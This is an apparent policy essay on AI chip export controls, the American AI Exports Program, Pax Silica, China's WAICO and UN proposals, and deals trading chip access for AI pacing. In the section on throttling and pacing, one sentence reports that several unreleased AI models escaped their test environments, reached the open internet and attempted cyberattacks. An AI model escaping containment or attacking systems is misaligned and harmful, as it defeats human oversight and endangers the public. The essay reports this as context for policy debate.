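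- **Models:** Americans must own at least 51% of the company behind a model. An American company may also deploy and support a foreign open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, but Chinese ones are excluded.
- **Security:** Commerce considers whether a package fits American cybersecurity standards or comparable ones suited to the buyer's market.

In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the models, but only for its home country. The criteria cover cybersecurity, privacy and ownership, but do not require tests for dangerous capabilities.

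American diplomats promote the chosen packages, which can also get priority in export licensing and referrals for federal loans, though the Department of Commerce guarantees neither a licence nor a loan. The department received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and named the first 33 packages on 16 November. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, after the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". In one package, the software company Salesforce combines its cloud service and AI agents with its own models and those of other companies (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

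It is too early to say whether American rules will follow the chips. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Such deals give Washington little new influence over the buyer. The April notice gives some grounds for worrying that the programme will approve them, because it sets no limit on the number of packages and commits the administration to designating every proposal found to be in the national interest.

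### Pax Silica

Helberg's project, Pax Silica, is a partnership of governments covering the AI supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The Netherlands, home of ASML, and the United Arab Emirates attended the launch without signing. The signatories committed to joint projects, shared investment and safeguards for sensitive technologies, according to Particle.news' *U.S. and Partners Sign Pax Silica to Build Trusted AI Supply Chains*.

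The State Department said the Pax Silica partnership was "not about isolating others", The Tribune reported. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the department had always presented it as more about AI than about chips, but some observers still saw a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

Nine more parties joined the declaration at a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). By August it had 25 signatories. That month the State Department launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

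By August, 35 countries had also signed Pax Silica's separate AI Opportunity Statement, which ITIF says is about widening access to AI and encouraging its development and use. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* probably refers to the same document when it describes a declaration on regulatory policy with nearly three dozen signatories. The statement shows that a supply-chain partnership can get governments to endorse an American position on AI. But governments sign statements more readily than they change laws, and some signatories may have already favoured light regulation.

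### Licensing the H200

In December 2025 President Trump applied the argument to China itself. He announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to "approved customers" there and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America", DW reported. The decision did not cover the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to Fortune (2025). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau press release that the sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

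The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Besides meeting the performance limits and the customer-screening requirement, an exporter has to show that:

- the sales will not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users;
- China's total will not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same chip since its launch, measured in TPP;
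- an independent American laboratory will check each shipment, usually by testing a sample, before it leaves the United States;
- the chips are not for military or intelligence use.

For each type of chip, the second condition allows one sale to China for every two in the United States. The limit is based on cumulative US sales, so it stops rising once American customers switch to newer chips.

The government collects its 25% through an import duty. BIS offers case-by-case review only for chips exported from the United States and still presumes denial for chips sent to China directly from Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, where they incur the duty. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes this duty, which applies to certain advanced chips not intended for American use.

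*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October. By then Beijing was restricting imports, and on 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The licensing policy remained in place.

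### Partners and China

Supporters often conflate the claim that sales to partner countries spread American rules with the claim that sales to China create dependence. In a partner country, the government may welcome American advice, and an American company may run the data centre. In China, regulators decide which AI services can open to the public, whatever chips those services use. BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, but supporters of sales to China mainly hope that Chinese developers will stay with Nvidia's CUDA software, Huawei will lose orders, and Washington will be able to cut off a supply that China depends on.

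Many people accept the case for selling American chips to partner countries but reject the case for selling them to China. The Carnegie Endowment wanted better treatment for India, Israel and Poland, along with tougher action against smuggling to China. Anthropic also distinguishes between partners and China. These groups and Huang's camp therefore largely agree on selling to partners, and disagree mainly about China.

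Selling chips, even to partners, is not enough to spread American rules. After May 2025, data centres in Southeast Asia could import Nvidia's chips freely and rent them to Chinese companies. Parekh cites a ChinaTalk figure that Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand imported about $80 billion of AI chips in 2026. ByteDance reportedly accounted for nearly 70% of the business of one data centre operator, DayOne. Chinese laboratories trained models on the American chips in these data centres, and faced restrictions only after Nvidia, and later the US Commerce Department, imposed them.

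Open-weight models connect the two claims. A Chinese laboratory that builds its models on Nvidia chips will usually publish code that works well on them, which gives users in other countries a reason to buy Nvidia. If Chinese laboratories moved to Huawei's Ascend chips, their models could lead those users to buy Huawei instead. This is probably the best reason for treating sales to China as part of a worldwide strategy.

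### Training a rival's models

Critics object that chips sold to China will train Chinese models regardless of the software they run. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips to China*, a forum post, puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s, an average of estimates from the think tank CNAS. It estimates that the new policy could add between 700,000 and 900,000 H200s. The lower figure is the number Nvidia had in stock at the time, and the higher is the post's estimate of the most the rule would allow. With those imports, China's new supply would be about three times what Huawei could provide alone.

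The same figures give a rough measure of dependence:

American share of new supply = American chips ÷ (American chips + Chinese chips)

With 700,000 to 900,000 H200s, the share would be 64% to 70%, excluding smuggled and rented chips. China could not make enough chips of its own, so the H200s would both help it and make it dependent. If Huawei doubled its output, the share would fall to 47% to 54%. China would also keep every chip it had already received if the United States later cut off sales.

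Supporters reply that the H200 is a second-tier chip, that the rule caps the quantity, and that Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad anyway. The last point has been weaker since Washington restricted remote access in November 2026. Their better argument is that, if AI progress is gradual, slowing Huawei over the next ten years may justify helping Chinese laboratories for a year or two. But the leverage would come too late if the next few years are decisive.

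The licence terms also make Chinese companies less likely to depend on American chips. A company knows that American customers come first, that it cannot buy the best chips, and that its allowance may stop growing. Relying on this supply for long would be a considerable risk.

### Chinese models on American chips

Open-weight models also weaken the link between hardware and rules. A foreign company can buy American chips, download a Chinese model and run it without anyone's permission. The Commerce Department excludes Chinese models from the export packages, but the April notice allows customers to buy some layers without the others, and the single-deal option makes buying hardware alone even easier.

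Nvidia's interests differ from the government's here, because it earns the same from a chip whether the chip runs a Chinese or an American model. Huang gave Nvidia's backing to open-source AI, and Rhodium Group reports that Sacks suggested this backing partly explained the leaks that led to Huang's resignation.

Supporters can answer that hardware influence is still worth having, because whoever supplies the chips can require secure data centres and screened customers, whichever model runs there. But this falls short of the executive order's goal of spreading American governance models, since a Chinese model's developer has already decided which requests the model refuses and how it treats political subjects.

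### Buyers who fear being cut off

A seller known to cut off supply also gives its customers a reason to look for other suppliers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce announced licence requirements for AI chips going to five more countries on the day it named its 33 export packages. One of them was Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica. In June, Washington had briefly cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Helberg defended those curbs as a way to keep infrastructure safe (*Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*, The Star, 2026).

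The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes reassuring buyers by putting the infrastructure in their own countries and using confidential computing, which protects data from the data centre's operator even while chips are processing it. IFP would also give governments tools to evaluate American AI for themselves. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) argues that the Commerce Department should offer openness and competition as an alternative to AI sovereignty, the idea that a country should control the AI it depends on.

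These measures would ease fears of spying or foreign control of data. They would do less for a buyer worried that its next order of chips could be blocked, and Washington can't fully remove that worry without giving up the leverage that the argument depends on. It could ease the worry and keep some leverage by stating in advance what conduct would lead it to cut off supply. Buyers who kept to the terms would then have less reason to turn to Huawei, though Washington would lose the freedom to add new demands later.

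## Beijing's case for open access to chips and rules made through the UN

The Chinese government appeals to buyers who fear being cut off by arguing that no country should be able to withhold AI technology from another, and that AI rules should come from bodies in which every country has a say. It has made this case in speeches, action plans and UN texts since 2023, while also trying to end China's dependence on foreign chips.

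### The Global AI Governance Initiative and the UN resolution

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington widened its chip controls. The timing may have been a coincidence, since governments prepare such texts well in advance. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), Beijing opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". These objections closely fit the chip controls, although the text names neither the United States nor chips.

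Much of the rest, including risk-based testing, human control of AI, privacy and ethical review, would be unremarkable in a Western document. The two more distinctive principles are that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system, and that foreign suppliers must respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve. The sovereignty principle protects China's censorship as well as the independence of smaller states. Beijing also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

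China then raised equal access to AI at the UN General Assembly. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced a resolution on 1 July 2024 and said that most people, especially in developing countries, did not yet have real access to AI, according to China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024). More than 140 countries co-sponsored the resolution and the Assembly adopted it unanimously, according to Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024).

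The wording of the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) helps explain why Washington did not object. The resolution covers only non-military AI, and it encourages technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can still refuse. Like most General Assembly resolutions, it is not binding. A government that defends its chip controls on military grounds could keep them and still support every paragraph, including the call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, which sounds like a criticism of export controls. The vote is therefore little evidence of whether governments think the controls are illegitimate, though it is good evidence that most of them want wider access to AI.

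### The 2025 Action Plan

On 26 July 2025, three days after President Trump ordered the promotion of American AI exports, Beijing published a more detailed programme, the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2025). Beijing wants the UN to be the "main channel" for digital governance and backs two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue on AI governance. It also wants countries to remove technology barriers, build data centres and computing power faster, agree on a single system of computing standards, and help the Global South (roughly, developing countries) gain real access to AI.

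The plan asks only for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", so Beijing accepts that governments may hold back sensitive technology. The plan doesn't explain who should decide what is sensitive.

Chinese ministries issued another plan in July 2026 covering eight areas, including access to computing power, open-source development and training, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

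### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference where the 2025 plan was published. He warned delegates of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).

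By August WAICO had 37 members: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, 5 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 3 in Europe. The members listed in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) include Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil, South Africa, Russia and Serbia. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China was the first country to ratify, that WAICO had 38 founding members, and that it was still being set up, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

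A council will make WAICO's decisions and a secretariat will carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities: building members' AI skills and capacity, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. None of these involves binding rules or the power to allocate chips.

The membership also limits what WAICO could do about chips. Its members can agree that everyone should have equal access to compute, but they can't provide it. No country on the August list is home to a company that controls one of the chokepoints in AI chip production. The list also includes none of the seven founding signatories of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, which has several of the main suppliers. WAICO's members are mostly customers. The exception is China, whose factories make AI chips, but only a small fraction of what American companies supply.

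China's own offers have been more modest. In Shanghai the day after the signing, Xi offered the developing world 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, an average of 1,000 a year (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He also offered AI cooperation centres with six regional and multinational groups and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

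### Xi at the APEC summit

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, just before Xi hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry said the next day that the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted the semiconductor supply chain, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026).

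Xi made the same case in more general terms. On 18 November, hours before President Trump landed in Shenzhen, he told business leaders that "unilateralism and protectionism are rampant". He also called for closer cooperation on AI and for supply chains to remain "stable and unimpeded" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*, 2026). The next day, as the American rule took effect, he proposed that APEC members build an open ecosystem for innovation, encourage the broad use of AI, and work together on data governance and secure cross-border data flows. He also called for a "nondiscriminatory environment for cooperation" in science and technology (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

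APEC's members include the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so Xi was addressing the suppliers that WAICO lacks. But APEC works by consensus and its commitments are voluntary, so his proposals put little pressure on them.

### Why Beijing treats access as part of governance

Chinese officials rarely set out their argument in full, but their texts suggest the following reasoning. A country needs compute to develop AI. Wang and Jiang, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, write that a few countries and leading companies have concentrated advantages in computing power and standard-setting. A government that can refuse to supply chips can make other countries accept its AI rules, including rules that keep them behind. Those countries had no part in writing the rules and cannot reject them without risking their chip supply, so they comply without really consenting. On this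 reasoning, equal access to hardware is one of the conditions for legitimate rules. In Shanghai, Xi called more generally for international cooperation and help for developing countries to prevent "new historical injustice in AI".

American policy partly supports Beijing's argument. In January 2026, Washington made H200 sales subject to limits on transferring model weights, which neither China's legislature nor any international body had agreed to. Amodei's proposed coalition would likewise make access to chips depend on standards its members set.

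However, an equal right to develop AI doesn't oblige anyone to sell the equipment. Governments routinely refuse to export goods with military uses. Xi opposes "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which implies that some security restrictions are reasonable. So the disagreement is about how broad those restrictions should be and who should judge them.

Beijing's case is weakest on military use, because the same chip can train a model for a hospital or for an army. In the 2023 Initiative, Beijing asked countries to be "prudent and responsible" about military AI, but neither that text nor the 2025 plan proposes a way to check how a buyer uses its chips. Neither document would reassure an American official who expects some of the chips to reach the Chinese military.

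The argument is also stronger for poor countries than for China. Zambia, a WAICO member, has no realistic way to build its own AI chips or frontier models. China has some of the world's best AI companies. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of outside specialists, Johanna Costigan says she thinks China's claim to belong to the developing world is increasingly strained.

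### Self-reliance as protection against foreign rules

Beijing pairs its call for open access with a drive for technological self-reliance. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China's progress in science and technology "relies on independent innovation and open cooperation" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*, 2026).

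A foreign government's conditions on chip sales are only as strong as its threat to cut off supply. If American H200s had made up two-thirds of China's new AI chips, losing them would have badly hurt Chinese companies, so they would have had good reason to accept American terms. Every additional chip from Huawei makes such a loss less harmful. If China made all the chips it needed, it could ignore licence conditions on model weights or customers, because it would no longer need the licence. *Intertwined economies, diverging systems* (Chaisse, 2025) describes the contest over chips as one about "which economy sets the rules". Chaisse, a law professor in Hong Kong, thinks China is investing in domestic innovation so that outside powers cannot hold it back in future.

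Chinese chips could also make open access a more practical offer. A country that Washington turned down could buy from Huawei, if Huawei had chips to spare, and run an open-weight Chinese model on them. Tao reports that an open-source project already lets DeepSeek's V4-Pro model run on several types of Huawei's Ascend hardware.

Beijing's call for open access to chips is in some tension with its aim of building up its own suppliers. To help those suppliers, it has limited Chinese purchases of Nvidia chips, closing part of the trade that it wants other countries to keep open. Beijing can reasonably reply that a country threatened with being cut off has to prepare, but this is only part of the explanation, because China's main chip programmes began years before the American controls. The controls probably made an existing ambition more urgent.

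Self-reliance could also weaken Beijing's commitment to equal access. While China is short of chips, it gains from a principle that would require others to supply them. If it became a large exporter, the same principle would limit its freedom to choose its customers.

### China's rules at home

Beijing's objection is not to regulation as such, as three sets of domestic rules show:

- **Registration:** The security assessments and registration required since August 2023 cover generative AI services that could sway public opinion.
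- **Labelling:** Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Some labels must be visible to users, and others go into the file's metadata.
- **Cybersecurity:** Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added a provision on AI. It combines state support for research and computing infrastructure with ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

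These rules apply mainly to services and content. The generative AI rules do not cover a model that its developer never offers to the public in mainland China. Beijing can consistently favour both free trade in chips and strict control of AI because it regulates what companies do with AI, whereas Washington has regulated AI partly through the hardware.

The rules deal less with the dangers that worry Amodei, such as AI systems escaping human control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in the DigiChina forum that China imposes only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models that companies build their services on. That may be changing. In Shanghai, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes this was his first known reference to that risk in AI specifically, but she isn't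 sure he meant what Western safety researchers mean by it. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish.

Strict rules at home don't show that Beijing would accept international ones that bind it. Its emphasis on sovereignty suggests that it would want to keep the final say over AI in China.

### Disagreements among scholars and analysts in China

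Scholars in China disagree about what WAICO is for. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, follows the official account, in which the organisation gives developing countries a stronger voice. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* reports that Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects it to benefit China as well. He compares it to the Belt and Road Initiative, which expanded China's global presence through ports, railways and telecommunications, and thinks WAICO could extend that model to digital technology.

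Officials describe the American chip controls as coercion, but Chaisse treats them and China's mineral restrictions as moves in the same contest. He warns that both could slow the innovation that each government wants to speed up. His article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, so there is at least some room to say this in public.

Industry analysts stress different points about how soon self-reliance will pay off. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told the Global Times that Huawei and Cambricon chips could already handle many of the tasks of running trained models. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, thought the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" and named advanced lithography as a remaining bottleneck. Both could be right, because running a model is less demanding than training a new one. If so, domestic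 chips will free Chinese companies from American conditions for everyday AI services well before they do for the most advanced models.

### China's own restrictions on exports

China also restricts exports. Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium more than two months before Xi launched the Initiative in October 2023, and it later restricted rare earths. In 2020 it added algorithms that recommend content to its list of controlled technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. Arcesati mentions media reports that Beijing might also limit foreign access to Chinese open-source models. That would damage its most attractive offer to developing countries.

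Beijing defends its mineral controls on national security grounds, just as Washington defends its chip controls. It can also argue that the United States acted first, since its chip controls of October 2022 came before China's mineral licences. This is a fair defence of retaliation, but in making it Beijing abandons the general principle in the 2023 Initiative. If a government may restrict supplies when it thinks its security is at stake, Washington may do so too. To condemn American controls while defending its own, Beijing needs a test for when a restriction goes too far, which its main proposals lack.

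### The UN route as a bid for influence

Many outside observers think Beijing's real aim is influence. Schaefer calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way to move the Global South onto Chinese technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links the organisation to the success of Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3, which ranked in the top three on one performance index and cost much less to run than the leading American models.

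DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China’s Digital Silk Road* (2026) explains how cheap models could bring China influence. A country that adopts one layer of Chinese technology has a reason to choose compatible products for the next, and each addition makes switching more expensive. WAICO's plan to match suppliers with users could speed this up. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a European institute that studies Asia, suggests that treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body may be the wrong starting point.

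Critics also doubt WAICO's connection to the UN. It operates outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), although Beijing says the UN should be the main channel. Chinese officials reply that the organisation is a "useful supplement" to the UN, follows the UN Charter and does not replace existing bodies, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. They also say any country can join.

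This reply is reasonable but incomplete. Regional and specialised organisations often work alongside the UN, and a poor country can benefit from a training programme that also serves China's interests. Washington seeks influence in the same way. Its export programme relies on the same switching costs, and President Trump's order openly aims to spread American governance models. But Beijing claims to be acting for everyone, so there is reason to judge it more strictly.

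Beijing says that AI should respect cultural diversity, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to develop its own language model. Taiwan is basing the model on its government data and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese models.

The UN also suits China's interests. Most of its members buy AI technology and few could supply advanced chips, so a majority is likely to favour wider access. General Assembly resolutions would also place few binding limits on Chinese developers. Beijing could answer the suspicion of self-interest by accepting rules that constrain it, such as international testing of Chinese models before their release. The 2025 plan takes a small step in this direction by proposing platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments.

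## The case for negotiating chips and AI rules together

Beijing wants open access to chips and has offered few limits on its own AI companies in return. Amodei wants China to accept limits on AI but would still restrict its access to chips. Under either proposal, the other country would make the larger concession. A smaller group of analysts would negotiate chips and AI rules together. A limit on AI development is mostly a limit on what people do with chips, so two rivals can hardly agree on such a limit without also agreeing on how many chips each gets. Under a deal on chips alone, the seller may be equipping a rival to overtake it.

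### Throttling in exchange for pacing

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib made this case in October 2026, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for a slowdown. Several unreleased models had recently escaped from their test environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib think China will refuse any pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Under their proposal, subtitled "Trade Throttling for Pacing", Washington would threaten to throttle China's AI development, and would give up the threat in return for a deal under which both countries slow down.

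The United States can restrict Chinese AI in at least three ways. Refusing chip licences works gradually, withholding chipmaking equipment takes years to have its full effect, and ending remote access works at once.

Remote access is also the easiest concession to take back, because chips and machines already in China would stay there if a deal collapsed. Washington could restore access a few months at a time and stop if China broke the agreement. The remote-access rule of November 2026 gave Washington a restriction it could trade this way.

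### When a threat gives China a reason to sign

A small game shows why the threat has to be conditional. The payoffs are invented for illustration and do not come from Goldstein and Salib. Suppose that China values the four possible outcomes as follows:

- racing freely: 4
- mutual pacing with access to chips: 3
- racing under throttling: 2
- pacing under throttling: 1

China's best choice then depends on what Washington does in response.

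| Washington's policy | China's payoff if it races | China's payoff if it paces | China's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never throttle | 4 | 3 | Race |
| Always throttle | 2 | 1 | Race |
| Throttle only if China races | 2 | 3 | Pace |

If Washington restricts China's chip supply whether or not China races, China is worse off but still does better by racing than by holding back. American policy in 2026 was closer to this than to the conditional threat, since none of the conditions that BIS attached to H200 licences required China to limit its AI development. Unconditional controls may still be worth having because they slow China down, but they give Beijing no reason to sign a pacing deal.

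Beijing would also have to believe both halves of the offer. Let p be the probability, as Beijing sees it, that Washington throttles China if it races. Let q be the probability that Washington supplies chips if China paces. China's expected payoffs are then:

racing = 2p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 2p

pacing = 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q

Pacing is Beijing's better choice when the probabilities it assigns to the threat and the promise add up to more than 1.5. Even if Beijing is certain of the threat, it will pace only if it thinks the promise is more likely than not to be kept. If it gives the threat a 90% chance and the promise a 50% chance, it races. The exact threshold means little because the payoffs are invented, but doubt about the promise can prevent a deal as easily as doubt about the threat.

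There are reasons to doubt both. Rhodium Group expects American policy to follow a muddled path, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing fortunes of the president's technology advisers keep Washington from committing itself. The American promise to slow down is also uncertain. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its edge over China (Qi 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Voters might be more willing to slow down. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly (quoted in josefely 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*).

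The payoffs could change. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that Beijing prefers a temporary gap in capability to permanent dependence on American chips. If he is right, the value to China of racing under throttling will rise from 2 as Huawei's chips improve. Once it passes 3, even a fully credible threat would no longer deter China from racing. The chips that Washington offers would also be worth less to China. Goldstein and Salib's proposal would therefore work only for a limited time, and nobody knows how long.

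If Singer is right that signs of catastrophic risk could change Beijing's mind, Chinese leaders might come to prefer mutual pacing to racing freely. Washington would then not need to threaten them.

### What counts as second place

A deal can treat both countries equally and still leave China behind. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and both countries agree to halve their pace. The American lead would still be six months of progress at the normal pace. If the countries instead agreed to a common ceiling, American companies would stop when they reached it and China would catch up.

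alesziegler, in *alesziegler's quick takes*, a tentative post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects either a continuing race or a deal with the same ceiling for both countries, since neither would accept a subordinate position. This is only one forum member's opinion, but it follows naturally from Goldstein and Salib's premise. A ceiling is the more likely form of a deal that China would sign, and it is also the form that costs the United States its lead.

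Letting China catch up creates a further problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a game-theoretic paper, examines a plan in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They pause AI development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Under the paper's assumptions, both countries gain if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone is exposed. The agreement lasts only while each country would still have time to respond to a secret advance by the other. When the two are evenly matched, they have that time only if a cheater would need a long lead to win outright. If a few weeks' advantage were decisive, neither government could safely wait for proof of cheating.

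The timing of a deal matters as well as its terms. A pause that begins when AI is already highly capable leaves less time to respond, and by then China may also need fewer American chips.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to cover chips and AI limits in one text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted 15 articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. They propose halting progress toward superintelligence, not just slowing it, until researchers can build it safely, which they say could take decades.

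The main limits on compute are:

- **Banned training:** Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, one-tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.
- **Supervised training:** Anyone planning to use between 10^22 and 10^24 operations must submit the code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run.
- **Existing models:** Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations for further training of a model that predates the agreement.
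- **Chip clusters:** Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared facility, open to monitoring. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters.

The first limit is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 operations to train its R1 model, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, according to an estimate they cite. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take fewer than 10^24 just over two years later. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training.

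The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster could run modest experiments, but a banned training run would take too long to be practical. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

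The draft's chip trade rules would reverse BIS's usual presumption against selling advanced chips to China. Sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to nonmembers a presumption of denial, so a country's access to chips would depend on whether it accepts the AI rules. Scher and colleagues count this access as an incentive to join. In the game, a country that joins gets the payoff of 3, and one that stays out faces throttling.

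China could not be sure of getting the chips, however. An international technical body would authorise each transfer, but Washington and Beijing could each veto its decisions. If Washington blocked a shipment to China, Beijing could block new chips for an American data centre in return. That risk might discourage both from blocking the other's chips first.

The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment, requiring both Washington and Beijing to agree to any sale, even between members. Scher and colleagues explain that a chip lasts a few years, while a factory could keep supplying a country long after that country had left the agreement. The draft also restricts research on faster AI chips and better ways to make them. This would make it hard for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia and for Nvidia to move further ahead. China would be equal to the United States in the models it could train but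 would remain behind in chipmaking, which Beijing might well regard as second place given how much it values self-reliance.

A country leaving the agreement must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. These terms are meant to deter a country from joining, collecting chips and then leaving. However, each government would also have to let much of its computing power depend on an agreement with its main rival.

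Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up the American lead and that there was no political will for it. They offer smaller steps instead. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They would then set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs. The governments would negotiate compute limits and test ways of verifying them only in the third stage.

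Some of the preparations could undermine this sequence. Scher and colleagues recommend research on chips that can report their location, a hotline between the governments, and joint standards for testing whether models could help people make biological weapons. They also want advanced chipmaking to stay in a small group of countries, with export controls that keep up with new technology. These last two measures make the eventual agreement easier to enforce, but they would look to Beijing much like the controls it already faces, and it would have to trust that Washington meant to relax them later.

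### Deterrence without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines chip policy with deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect a government to sabotage a rival's AI project if it fears the project will give the rival lasting dominance. The sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

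The chip part of their strategy is a form of non-proliferation. They want governments to track AI chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. The United States and China could share this aim while remaining rivals. The strategy also includes making more chips in the United States, because the country depends so heavily on Taiwan for them.

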